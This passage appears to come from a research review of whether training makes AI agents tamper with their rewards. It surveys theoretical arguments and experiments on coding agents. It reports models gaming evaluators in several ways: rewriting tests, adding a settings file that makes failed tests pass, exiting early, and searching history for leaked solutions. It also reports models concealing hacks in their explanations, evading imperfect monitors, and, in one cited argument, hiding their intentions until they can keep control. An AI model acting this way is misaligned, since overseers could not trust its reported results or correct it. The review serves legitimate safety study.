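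The check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also doesn't stop an agent from gaming a flawed reward that it has already learned to value. For the same reason, the check could reject a valid correction. An agent that had learned to value rocks might discard experiences that would teach it to prefer diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a bad starting point can entrench bad preferences.

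None of these studies trained a large model to judge its future by its current reward function. Carroll and colleagues note that training chatbots over long conversations with a fixed reward model could resemble judging the chatbots by users' initial preferences. But a fixed reward model protects the reward function mainly by keeping it out of the chatbot's reach, so the incentive to tamper remains. The closest test on a language model is probably the MONA experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, though MONA removes only the incentive to influence later steps.

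## Whether training on reward produces agents that tamper

A training rule that rewards tampering doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will have a motive to tamper. For example, two travel assistants trained on user ratings could have identical training records but different goals. One might try to get high ratings, while the other tries to arrange good trips, which usually earned high ratings in training. If both later gained access to the database that stores the ratings, only the first would have a motive to edit it.

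### Inferring the goal from the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would end up like the first assistant. The agent it considers must infer its goal from its observations, including its rewards, while planning in a world it doesn't fully know. Everything the travel assistant has seen fits two explanations, either that its goal is good trips and the ratings are information about them, or that its goal is to receive high ratings. The paper describes this as a failure to tell a message from its referent, the thing it is about. The argument needs roughly six premises.

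1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations for what it observes, so it considers both.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward to learn something useful.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that the designer intended.
4. It can test the two explanations against each other at little cost, for example by altering a single rating.
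5. If its range of actions is rich enough, some plan for taking control of the reward probably exists.
6. It can probably defeat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

An agent can have reason to tamper even if it doesn't start out believing that ratings are the goal. Suppose it gives that explanation a 10% chance and otherwise thinks trips are the goal. Arranging trips is worth 0.6 per step under either explanation, while tampering is worth 1 if ratings are the goal and 0 if trips are. Tampering at every step would therefore average only 0.1 per step. But if one step of tampering would show which explanation is right, the agent has a 90% chance of losing 0.6 once and a 10% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 at every step from then on. At a discount factor of 0.99, the test is worth $0.1\times40-0.9\times0.6=3.46$ on average. At 0.9 it is worth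 $-0.14$, so the agent does better to keep arranging trips.

Neither the test nor any other observation can refute the idea that the rating itself was the goal, because the number the agent receives is always the number in the database, whatever happened on the trip. An agent that favours the other explanation can still dismiss the altered rating as a false message. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. That premise fails for Everitt and colleagues' direct learner, which discounts messages it has forged, because the designer has supplied the bias.

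Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on six premises all being true. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be only 26%. They are probably not independent, since a more capable agent satisfies several of them more easily.

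### Reinterpreting past rewards

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that had no chance to tamper with its feedback during training could still start later. It compares the agent to a bear cub trained to perform tricks for fish. The training works until the bear is strong enough to take the fish out of the trainer's hands.

A computer program's reward is a number stored in memory. A capable agent that thinks about its past might notice that every success, whatever the task, ended with a high value in the same memory location. It could then reinterpret all its earlier rewards as rewards for that value. If it gained access to the location, it could give itself the maximum at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked. Bengio and colleagues consider this reinterpretation the only correct way for such an agent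 to generalise, though the agent would need to understand computing and machine learning well.

The agent would also have to avoid being switched off. Bengio and colleagues expect it to hide its intentions and behave well until it had a workable plan for keeping control. If they are right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that an agent won't tamper.

Their conclusion concerns a "reward-motivated" agent, and the analogy assumes that motive, since a bear wants fish before anyone trains it. A network's reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust the network, and there may be no such number after training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if none arrive. Their opponents doubt that training gives an agent this aim.

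### Reward as a reinforcer

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against the view that training on reward produces agents that tamper in 2022. In his account, a learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen the behaviour that preceded it and the internal computations that produced that behaviour. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the robot has never pressed the button that delivers the reward, training cannot have strengthened button-pressing.

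A policy gradient method with two actions shows how much depends on exploration. Let $p$ be the probability of tampering, $R$ the reward for it and $r$ the reward for honest work. If one parameter $\theta$ sets $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the average push on $\theta$ towards tampering is

$$p(1-p)(R-r).$$

With $R=10$ and $r=1$, the push is 2.25 when the agent tampers half the time, about 0.009 when it tampers once in a thousand attempts, and zero when it never does. Chance also matters, because an agent that tampers once in a million attempts on average has a 37% chance of not tampering in its first million. Africa and Ting's lemma does not include $p$, because it compares only the total rewards of different actions.

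Some learning algorithms are proven to reach the best policy eventually, but the proofs typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. A real robot that explored this way would soon destroy itself, so we can infer little from the proofs about what a real robot will learn.

The second step of Turner's argument concerns an agent that understands its situation. Suppose the robot has learned to care about clearing rubbish, and then discovers that pressing the button would train it to press the button more. It can predict that it would then clear less rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Bengio and colleagues start from the same discovery but reach the opposite conclusion, because they make a different assumption about what the agent already wants at that point.

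Contrary to a common objection, training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies reward in training. If a robot gets reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, a robot that wants full bins does as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

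People still disagree about how widely Turner's argument applies. He limited it to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. An agent built to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the LessWrong forum, reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is so.

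### What language models already know

In his 2022 argument, Turner assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after training had shaped its goals. But language models are trained on text about reward, tests and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Some of their early attempts may therefore already involve thinking about the score, and training can strengthen that thinking. Turner has since withdrawn this part of his argument for language models, though he still doubts that ordinary training will make reward their main goal.

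Some of Cohen and colleagues' premises fit language models better than others. Current models can easily come up with both explanations of their goal, and a coding agent may be able to test them with a single command that edits a file. It is much less clear whether models weigh the risks and benefits of such an experiment. The premise about bias is the most doubtful. Training data includes many texts in which people run tests to find out whether a program works, which should favour the intended explanation, but it also includes stories about machines that seize their own reward, which could favour the other.

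The last two premises concern keeping control over time when people resist. They matter for the catastrophe that Cohen and Hutter describe, but not for most of the tampering in experiments, because an agent can edit a single test even if neither premise holds.

Experiments can show that training makes tampering more common, but showing why a model tampers is harder. A coding agent that edits a test may want a high reward, be trying to satisfy a user who asked for passing tests, or be repeating something that worked before. Even a model that writes "this will get a higher reward" in its reasoning may only mean that it is doing the task well. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would have to let the model choose, in many different settings, between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward.

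### From easy gaming to rewriting the reward

Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, tested whether learning to game simple tasks leads a model to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasing scope for gaming, beginning with sycophancy. They then put it in an environment where it could rewrite its own reward function, something it had never done in training. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used models much weaker than today's.

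The model sometimes tampered with its feedback, in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That rate covers only tampering, not reward hacking in general. Neither further training against gaming nor training the model to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

The result partly supports both sides. A habit of gaming can carry over to a kind of tampering that training never directly rewarded, which contradicts the simplest reading of Turner's argument. But if gaming had made reward the model's overriding goal, the model should have tampered far more often, given how easy it was.

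### Spread to other misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used training closer to what companies do. They told a model about three ways to fool an evaluator, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where these tricks worked. The tricks were exiting early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes. All three count as tampering in the broad sense.

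The model learned to use the tricks and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted sabotage while working on code. Some of its final answers looked safe although the reasoning behind them didn't.

Changing the instructions during training changed how far the misbehaviour spread. When the researchers told the model that exploiting the evaluator was acceptable, it still learned to do so, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The model learned different things from the same reward depending on whether the tampering broke a rule. This is easier to explain if reward reinforces a way of behaving than if it simply teaches the model to want reward.

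In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on hard programming problems where the same three tricks were available. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the vulnerable evaluator and failed a stricter one that blocked all three. When the instructions described the tricks, forbidding them delayed and reduced tampering but did not prevent it. One of the models could still identify the tricks as hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

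In a second version of the experiment, the models read documents about the test environment before reinforcement learning, and their instructions didn't mention hacking. Tampering emerged in all four models. The explanations that accompanied the hacks often concealed them, although nothing in the reward required concealment. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B left the hack out or presented it as legitimate in nearly every case, and the other two models, both from the Qwen family, did so in about 30% of cases.

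### Tampering from the first training step

Wu and Tang supplied no such documents, yet their models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step. The models' general knowledge of programming was enough to meet the exploration condition for this simple kind of tampering.

The training algorithm helps explain why tampering later took over when the models rarely found correct solutions. Group relative policy optimisation has the model write several answers to the same problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, and then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If a fraction $f$ of the answers earn the full reward and the rest earn one lower amount, each success scores

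$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Suppose the model writes 16 answers. If only one passes, and it does so by rewriting the tests, it scores 3.9. If seven honest solutions also pass, they and the tampering answer each score 1. If all 16 pass, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore reinforces successful tampering most strongly on problems where honest attempts fail.

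Wu and Tang also looked for signs that the models internally associate tampering with three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of an evaluation. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. The sentences in a pair differed only in the concept. They used 60 pairs to find the average difference in the model's internal activity, and kept the other 20 to check it. Then they measured how strongly the model's activity showed that difference for each coding answer.

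The shortcut measure rose along with tampering during training. It also distinguished tampering from other answers almost perfectly, scoring 97 where guessing would score 50. Unrelated measures, such as verbosity and formality, scored between 51 and 57. The measures for deception and awareness of evaluation tracked tampering much less closely than the shortcut measure did.

The direction in the model's activity that represents shortcuts also hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have already had the concept and used it more as it learned to tamper. This fits opportunism better than a plan to deceive the evaluator or a newly formed desire for reward. The evidence is still only a correlation from two small models, and Wu and Tang didn't measure a concept of reward itself.

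Before each update, Wu and Tang reduced the reward for answers that scored above average on the shortcut measure. They report that this suppressed tampering more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activity while it wrote. One reason for caution is that Uesato and colleagues' penalised agent learned to evade its detector.

### Learning to tamper from another agent

An agent can also encounter tampering in another agent's code instead of discovering it on its own. Hu and colleagues showed 14 other models examples of passing programs written by two of their trained models. The examples came from problems the 14 models weren't given, so they showed a method but no answers. One trained model's programs mostly used the settings file that changes the test report, and the other's mostly ended the test run early.

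The table shows how often some of the models then tampered successfully in their own code.

| Model that read the examples | Settings file, 3 examples | Settings file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
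| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before the hacking-related training | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The models didn't learn from rewards during this test, so the figures measure how readily they tamper after seeing examples. Hu and colleagues think the models copied the settings file more readily because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure. Some models may therefore have copied it without recognising what it did. An early exit is harder to mistake for part of a solution, and the models copied it less often. A low rate may mean that a weak model lacked the skill to copy a trick or that a strong model refused to use it.

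Hu and colleagues also trained some source models only on the documents and others only with reinforcement learning. Neither kind passed on much tampering, presumably because neither tampered much itself. For these tricks, neither knowledge nor reinforcement had much effect alone. The result from Khalifa and colleagues' model, which had been exposed to a few cheats before reinforcement learning, is consistent with this.

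Tampering could also persist after its original source was gone. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each model saw passing programs from the model before it. Genuine solutions generally replaced tampering on the full set of problems, but on hard problems tampering persisted in several chains and became more common in some. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, comments justifying an early exit also became more frequent and more persuasive.

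Their analysis of these chains involves four quantities. Let $x$ be the share of passing programs that tamper, $k$ the number of examples each model sees, $\theta_1$ the chance that it tampers after seeing exactly one tampered example, and $u_0$ its chance of solving the problem honestly. While $x$ is small, a model sees one tampered example with a probability of about $kx$. Tampered passes then appear at a rate of about $kx\theta_1$ and honest ones at a rate of about $u_0$, so the new share is roughly

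$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

If each model is given five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single tampered one, tampering spreads when the models solve fewer than half the problems and dies out when they solve more. Tampering therefore spreads more easily between models that rarely succeed honestly, even when nobody is training them.

### Looking for answers that aren't there

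*Coding or Cheating?* tested whether models still look for a leaked answer when there is none. It ran nine models on 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per model on each task. The agents could read the project but not change it, and they had no network access. The project's history contained nothing from after the bug was fixed.

Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. They searched the project's history for the later repair, then its low-level storage for deleted versions, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. None of this is tampering, since the agents couldn't alter anything and only tried to read. It shows a willingness to bypass a task, which may or may not extend to interfering with its evaluation.

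*Coding or Cheating?* holds that the search is a "learned shortcut" that models picked up in training environments where answers did leak. The differences between models are consistent with that. All of them had the same tools, instructions and access, but in the second half of the tasks, Kimi K2.7 searched on one task out of ten, while two MiniMax models each searched on nine. Kimi's one search was on a task with a faulty build system, where the paper considers inspecting installed packages to be ordinary engineering. Across the whole set, Claude Opus 4.8 searched only on that task.

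But the models also differ in their general training, their size and their skill with such tools. *Coding or Cheating?* doesn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, or models trained in leaky environments with models trained in sealed ones. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closer because they share their initial training, but it still shows only an association. The transmission study does compare source models trained with and without reinforcement, but it measures tampering rather than this kind of search.

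Other explanations are possible. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that people often build benchmarks by copying a project as it was before a bug fix, and that the copy might still contain the fix. Public posts have described this weakness since 2025, so a model could have learned of it from them without ever being rewarded for exploiting it. In another run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. A human engineer might do the same if nobody had forbidden it, and the instructions, as *Coding or Cheating?* describes them, don't forbid it.

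The learned shortcut is a reasonable hypothesis, and the result is evidence against another hypothesis, that models cheat only when a leak is in plain view. But the models' persistence could be explained without a fixed habit, because they couldn't know in advance that the workspace was sealed. An agent that thought a leak was fairly likely would also keep trying one place after another.

### From artificial training to ordinary use

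All these experiments made tampering or cheating easier to observe than it would be in ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* offers a way to judge how much this matters. Its reviewers rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, covered the behaviour fully, and would apply to other settings. None got the top rating for applying to other settings.

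The reviewers accepted that the Denison experiment shows a model can move from gaming to tampering. They advised caution because the researchers had to construct the sequence of tasks that led there, and ordinary training may never contain such a sequence. They rated the overall evidence that models exploit flawed rewards as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability.

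Their searches ended in August 2025, so they didn't rate the later experiments, which replace the constructed sequence with other artificial conditions. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues required only that the model know the tricks and train on coding tasks where they worked. Real models probably already know some of the tricks, because test software is publicly documented, and real training tasks have had such flaws. This result is therefore more likely than Denison's to carry over to real training, at least where the developer hasn't found and fixed the flaws.

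Wu and Tang gave their models write access to the tests, which made tampering unusually easy, and they acknowledge that companies don't typically configure coding systems this way. Their finding that tampering becomes dominant when models rarely succeed honestly should apply to other systems better than their measured rates of tampering do, because it follows partly from how the training algorithm compares answers. The rates depend on the write access, which a developer can remove.

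Models may also behave differently because they notice they are being tested. In the run where DeepSeek searched for a leaked repair, it had recognised its workspace as a benchmark, and it searched partly because benchmarks often leak. It might have searched less in a customer's project. By contrast, the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe would behave well in any test it recognised and tamper only where it expected to get away with it.

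## Whether greater capability makes tampering more likely

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models, and stronger ones may behave differently. Kumar and colleagues expected tampering to become more likely as agents became more capable. Their argument has three steps.

1. A more capable agent has less difficulty finding a way to tamper.
2. It also recognises more easily when tampering would raise its observed feedback.
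3. It is therefore more likely to tamper, unless its design directly addresses the incentive.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, that the agent acts on what it recognises, which Turner's rubbish-clearing robot wouldn't do.

Capable agents also get wider access, because people give them more to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who have coding agents build whole systems. The agents write more code than anyone can review, so automated tests become the main check on their work. An agent with a larger job usually needs more permissions, and some of those may make the tests easier for it to reach. Kumar and colleagues likewise expected systems to have more ways to influence their feedback as they became better at understanding and shaping their surroundings.

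*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence for the second step. It probed models directly to measure how well they had learned to model their evaluator. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 on the paper's index, and its hack rate was 0.08. Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and their instruction-tuned versions scored between 0.68 and 0.82. Models began to hack visibly only after they had developed a measurable grasp of the evaluator. The paper also suggests that safety training can partly keep a model from using exploits it recognises. The hack rate covers reward hacking in general, not just tampering.

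### How ability changes the break-even point

In the earlier example, the chance of success at which tampering breaks even depended on the number $k$ of steps without reward, the honest reward $r$, the reward for successful tampering $R$ and the discount factor $\gamma$.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a more capable agent needs fewer steps to tamper and succeeds more often, and that both favour tampering. But a more capable agent also does its task better, which raises $r$, so it gives up more reward during the steps that earn nothing and has less to gain after them. The table gives the break-even probability when tampering yields a reward of 10 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$.

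| Honest reward per step | 10 unpaid steps | 5 unpaid steps | 1 unpaid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 | never pays | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 9 | never pays | never pays | 1.00 |

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to tamper, and its break-even probability is 0.21. It then improves at its task, which raises its reward for honest work from 1 to 5. If it now needs five steps to tamper, the break-even probability rises to 0.69. If it needs only one, it falls to 0.11. In theory, then, greater capability could make tampering more or less likely, depending on whether the agent improves faster at its task or at tampering.

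The reward a model earns from honest work may not stay high, because developers give better models harder tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that their models began to cheat at about the time their true reward levelled off or fell, as one would expect if honest work had stopped improving. The cheating could also have caused the change in true reward, since a model that passes by cheating stops learning the task. Harder tasks may also make cheating more difficult. The same models cheated less often on a set of harder programming problems than on an easier set, and Khalifa and colleagues think the cheats were harder to carry out.

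A more capable agent also understands its instructions better, which prevents some tampering caused by confusion about what is allowed. Whether a clear ban changes the calculation depends on what the agent cares about. If breaking the ban is as bad for the agent as losing 5 units of reward per step, tampering is worth 5 per step instead of 10, and the break-even probability in the table's first cell rises from 0.21 to 0.47. An agent that cares only about observed reward loses nothing by breaking the ban, however well it understands the ban.

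Developers also train models against the exploits they know about, which lowers $R$ only for those exploits. If a monitor catches one exploit nine times in ten and cancels the reward, that exploit yields 1 per step on average, no more than honest work in the original example, while an exploit the monitor misses still yields 10.

### Abrupt shifts in simulated agents

An early systematic study found that greater capability often made reward hacking worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes) and scored the agents by the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

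In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability grew, and in four of those the agents switched abruptly to different behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars instead of their average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could join. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

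Other kinds of capability also had this effect. In the Atari game, the true and observed rewards rose together at first, but longer training eventually reduced the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the cars' acceleration reduced the true reward, even though the observed reward barely changed.

All five cases were gaming rather than tampering. In some other cases, greater capability did no harm. For example, when the Atari agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more true reward.

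The abrupt shifts are still relevant to tampering because the break-even inequality also has a threshold. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 5 per step, tampering yields 10, and an attempt succeeds half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an attempt that takes four steps without reward is worth slightly less than honest work, and one that takes three is worth slightly more. An agent that always chose the better option would go from never tampering to always trying as soon as it found a route one step shorter. Real agents don't choose the better option so consistently, but tests on a slightly weaker model could still give little warning.

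### Stronger coding models that hack less

Some later studies of language models found the opposite relationship. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in November 2025, used 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could edit everything in its working folder, which contained the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

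Gabor and colleagues found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less, on both the clear and the ambiguous problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher hacking rates on the ambiguous problems. Across all the models, there was no significant trend in hacking over time.

The ambiguous problems resemble the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*. Some of these problems were practically impossible to pass without hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests, so an agent that worked honestly could get almost no reward, however capable it was. This may be why hacking was much more common on the ambiguous problems.

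Almost none of the hacking was tampering, at least in the three commercial agents whose hacks Gabor and colleagues break down by type. On the nine ambiguous problems, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded test answers four times, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice, but none edited a test. On the 145 clear problems, Gemini CLI changed the test script once, though its solution was correct anyway. It also deleted the script in a few other runs after its solutions had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute these deletions to a trained habit of tidying up.

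An agent that solves a problem honestly doesn't need to cheat on it, which explains part of any fall in such rates. Claude Code hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the clear problems and Codex on 0.7%, but Codex also solved far more of them. Among the problems that each agent didn't solve legitimately, the rates are 3.6% and 3.0%. Claude Code hard-coded answers three times and Codex once, which is too few to rank the two agents, but the figures show how better programming can lower the overall rate without making an agent less willing to cheat when it is stuck. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

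*SpecBench*, which appeared in May 2026, has a similar difficulty. It consists of 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can see tests that check each feature by itself. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

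where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, so its gap was 65 percentage points. It could join tables, group rows and filter results, but it failed when a query combined all three.

Stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, but they call it a coarse proxy. Answering exam questions is a very different skill from building a database, and even more different from finding a way to tamper with the database's tests.

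A more serious problem is that every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests a model fails. The result therefore shows mainly that stronger models write better software. Deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from neglected edge cases, and Zhao and colleagues don't regard failures like the database's as deliberate hacking.

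*SpecBench* provides almost no evidence about tampering, because even the most blatant exploit it describes was gaming. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program managing the agent had already found a genuine compiler in the same run, but it chose the table because the compiler passed only 53% of the visible tests.

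Improvement at a fixed task may not carry over to real use. The gap in the worst tenth of runs started about 27 points higher for every tenfold increase in the length of the code, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models larger projects, the increase in size could cancel out some or all of the improvement.

### A rise and then a fall

In 2026, cheating became more common in new models, then much rarer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI also acknowledged some cheating in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

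METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. This can include tampering, but in METR's two examples the model extracted information instead of altering its feedback. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In the other, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often it sees cheating.

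The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. Anyone who plots cheating against capability therefore has to check that the capability score doesn't count successful cheating.

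In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared several generations of models. They checked 3,810 passing runs for passes the agent hadn't earned. They counted a violation only when the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to its grade. The table shows their results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks.

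| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits Kumar and colleagues' first step. On 70 of the 104 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol committed a violation and GPT-5.1 didn't, while the reverse happened on one. Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models reached weaknesses that the older ones hadn't, rather than only exploiting the same ones more reliably.

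Most of these violations weren't tampering, however. The agents typically looked up the official solution in the project's version history, which leaves the tests and the scoring unchanged. A decline in these lookups also explains most of the later fall. Across the five benchmarks that Luo and colleagues studied, the number of lookups dropped from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to one with GPT-6 Astra.

A model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall, because on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, still six times Fable 5.1's. The runs also differed in whether agents could reach the version history and the internet, so some of the newer models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. For that reason, Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

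OpenAI also reports improvement on its own tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides tampering. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems.

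Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found very large differences in reward hacking between recent models from different developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The test counts tampering with the scorer together with other shortcuts, such as when an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

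Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. This suggests that how a company trains its models matters a great deal, though the models may also differ in capability.

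Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their training, prompts, architecture and tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, makes this point and declines to infer any general effect of scale from the models' reward-hacking rates. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes with the same training and access, and record tampering separately from gaming. Pan and colleagues came close to this design, but their agents only gamed their rewards and did not tamper with them.

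### Removing the incentive or only the detected forms

The fall in cheating doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues, because their prediction makes an exception for designs that address the incentive. Countermeasures fit that exception only if they remove the reward for tampering. A developer can also make a model less willing to tamper, or block the routes it has used, which can leave the reward in place. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from its initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading could reduce the incentive, but the effect of the other changes on it is less clear.

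Blocking a known route can leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that agents could no longer read the solution in the version history. The recorded exploit failed when they replayed it, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven fresh attempts. After they removed the copy, no agent reached the protected material in four further attempts. This was unauthorised reading, but a designer who protects test files from editing could also leave another route open.

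Penalties have a similar weakness, as Uesato and colleagues found when their penalised agent learned to tamper in a way their detector missed. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw the same thing in a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a version of Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both its solution and the function that tested it, which gave it three ways to cheat:

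- replace the test with one that always passes;
- remove the part of the test that stops it from using a number more than once;
- change the puzzle to an easier one.

All three are tampering in the broad sense. Before reinforcement learning, the model did one of them, or something similar, in 4.7% of its answers. Ward and colleagues gave the model a monitor that always caught the first kind and never the other two.

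Without any countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. When training penalized every answer that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test entirely. But it removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% before training, and a developer relying on the monitor would have seen none of this tampering. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference.

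Ward and colleagues propose a different use for an imperfect monitor, called gradient routing. It works in four steps.

1. They add two groups of artificial neurons to the model, one meant to learn the wanted behaviour and the other the unwanted behaviour.
2. When the monitor doesn't flag an answer, training updates both groups.
3. When the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the second group, at double strength. The answer keeps its full reward.
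4. After training, the researchers switch off the second group.

They also trained the first group alone on ordinary programming problems where cheating was impossible, so that the model would still work without the second group.

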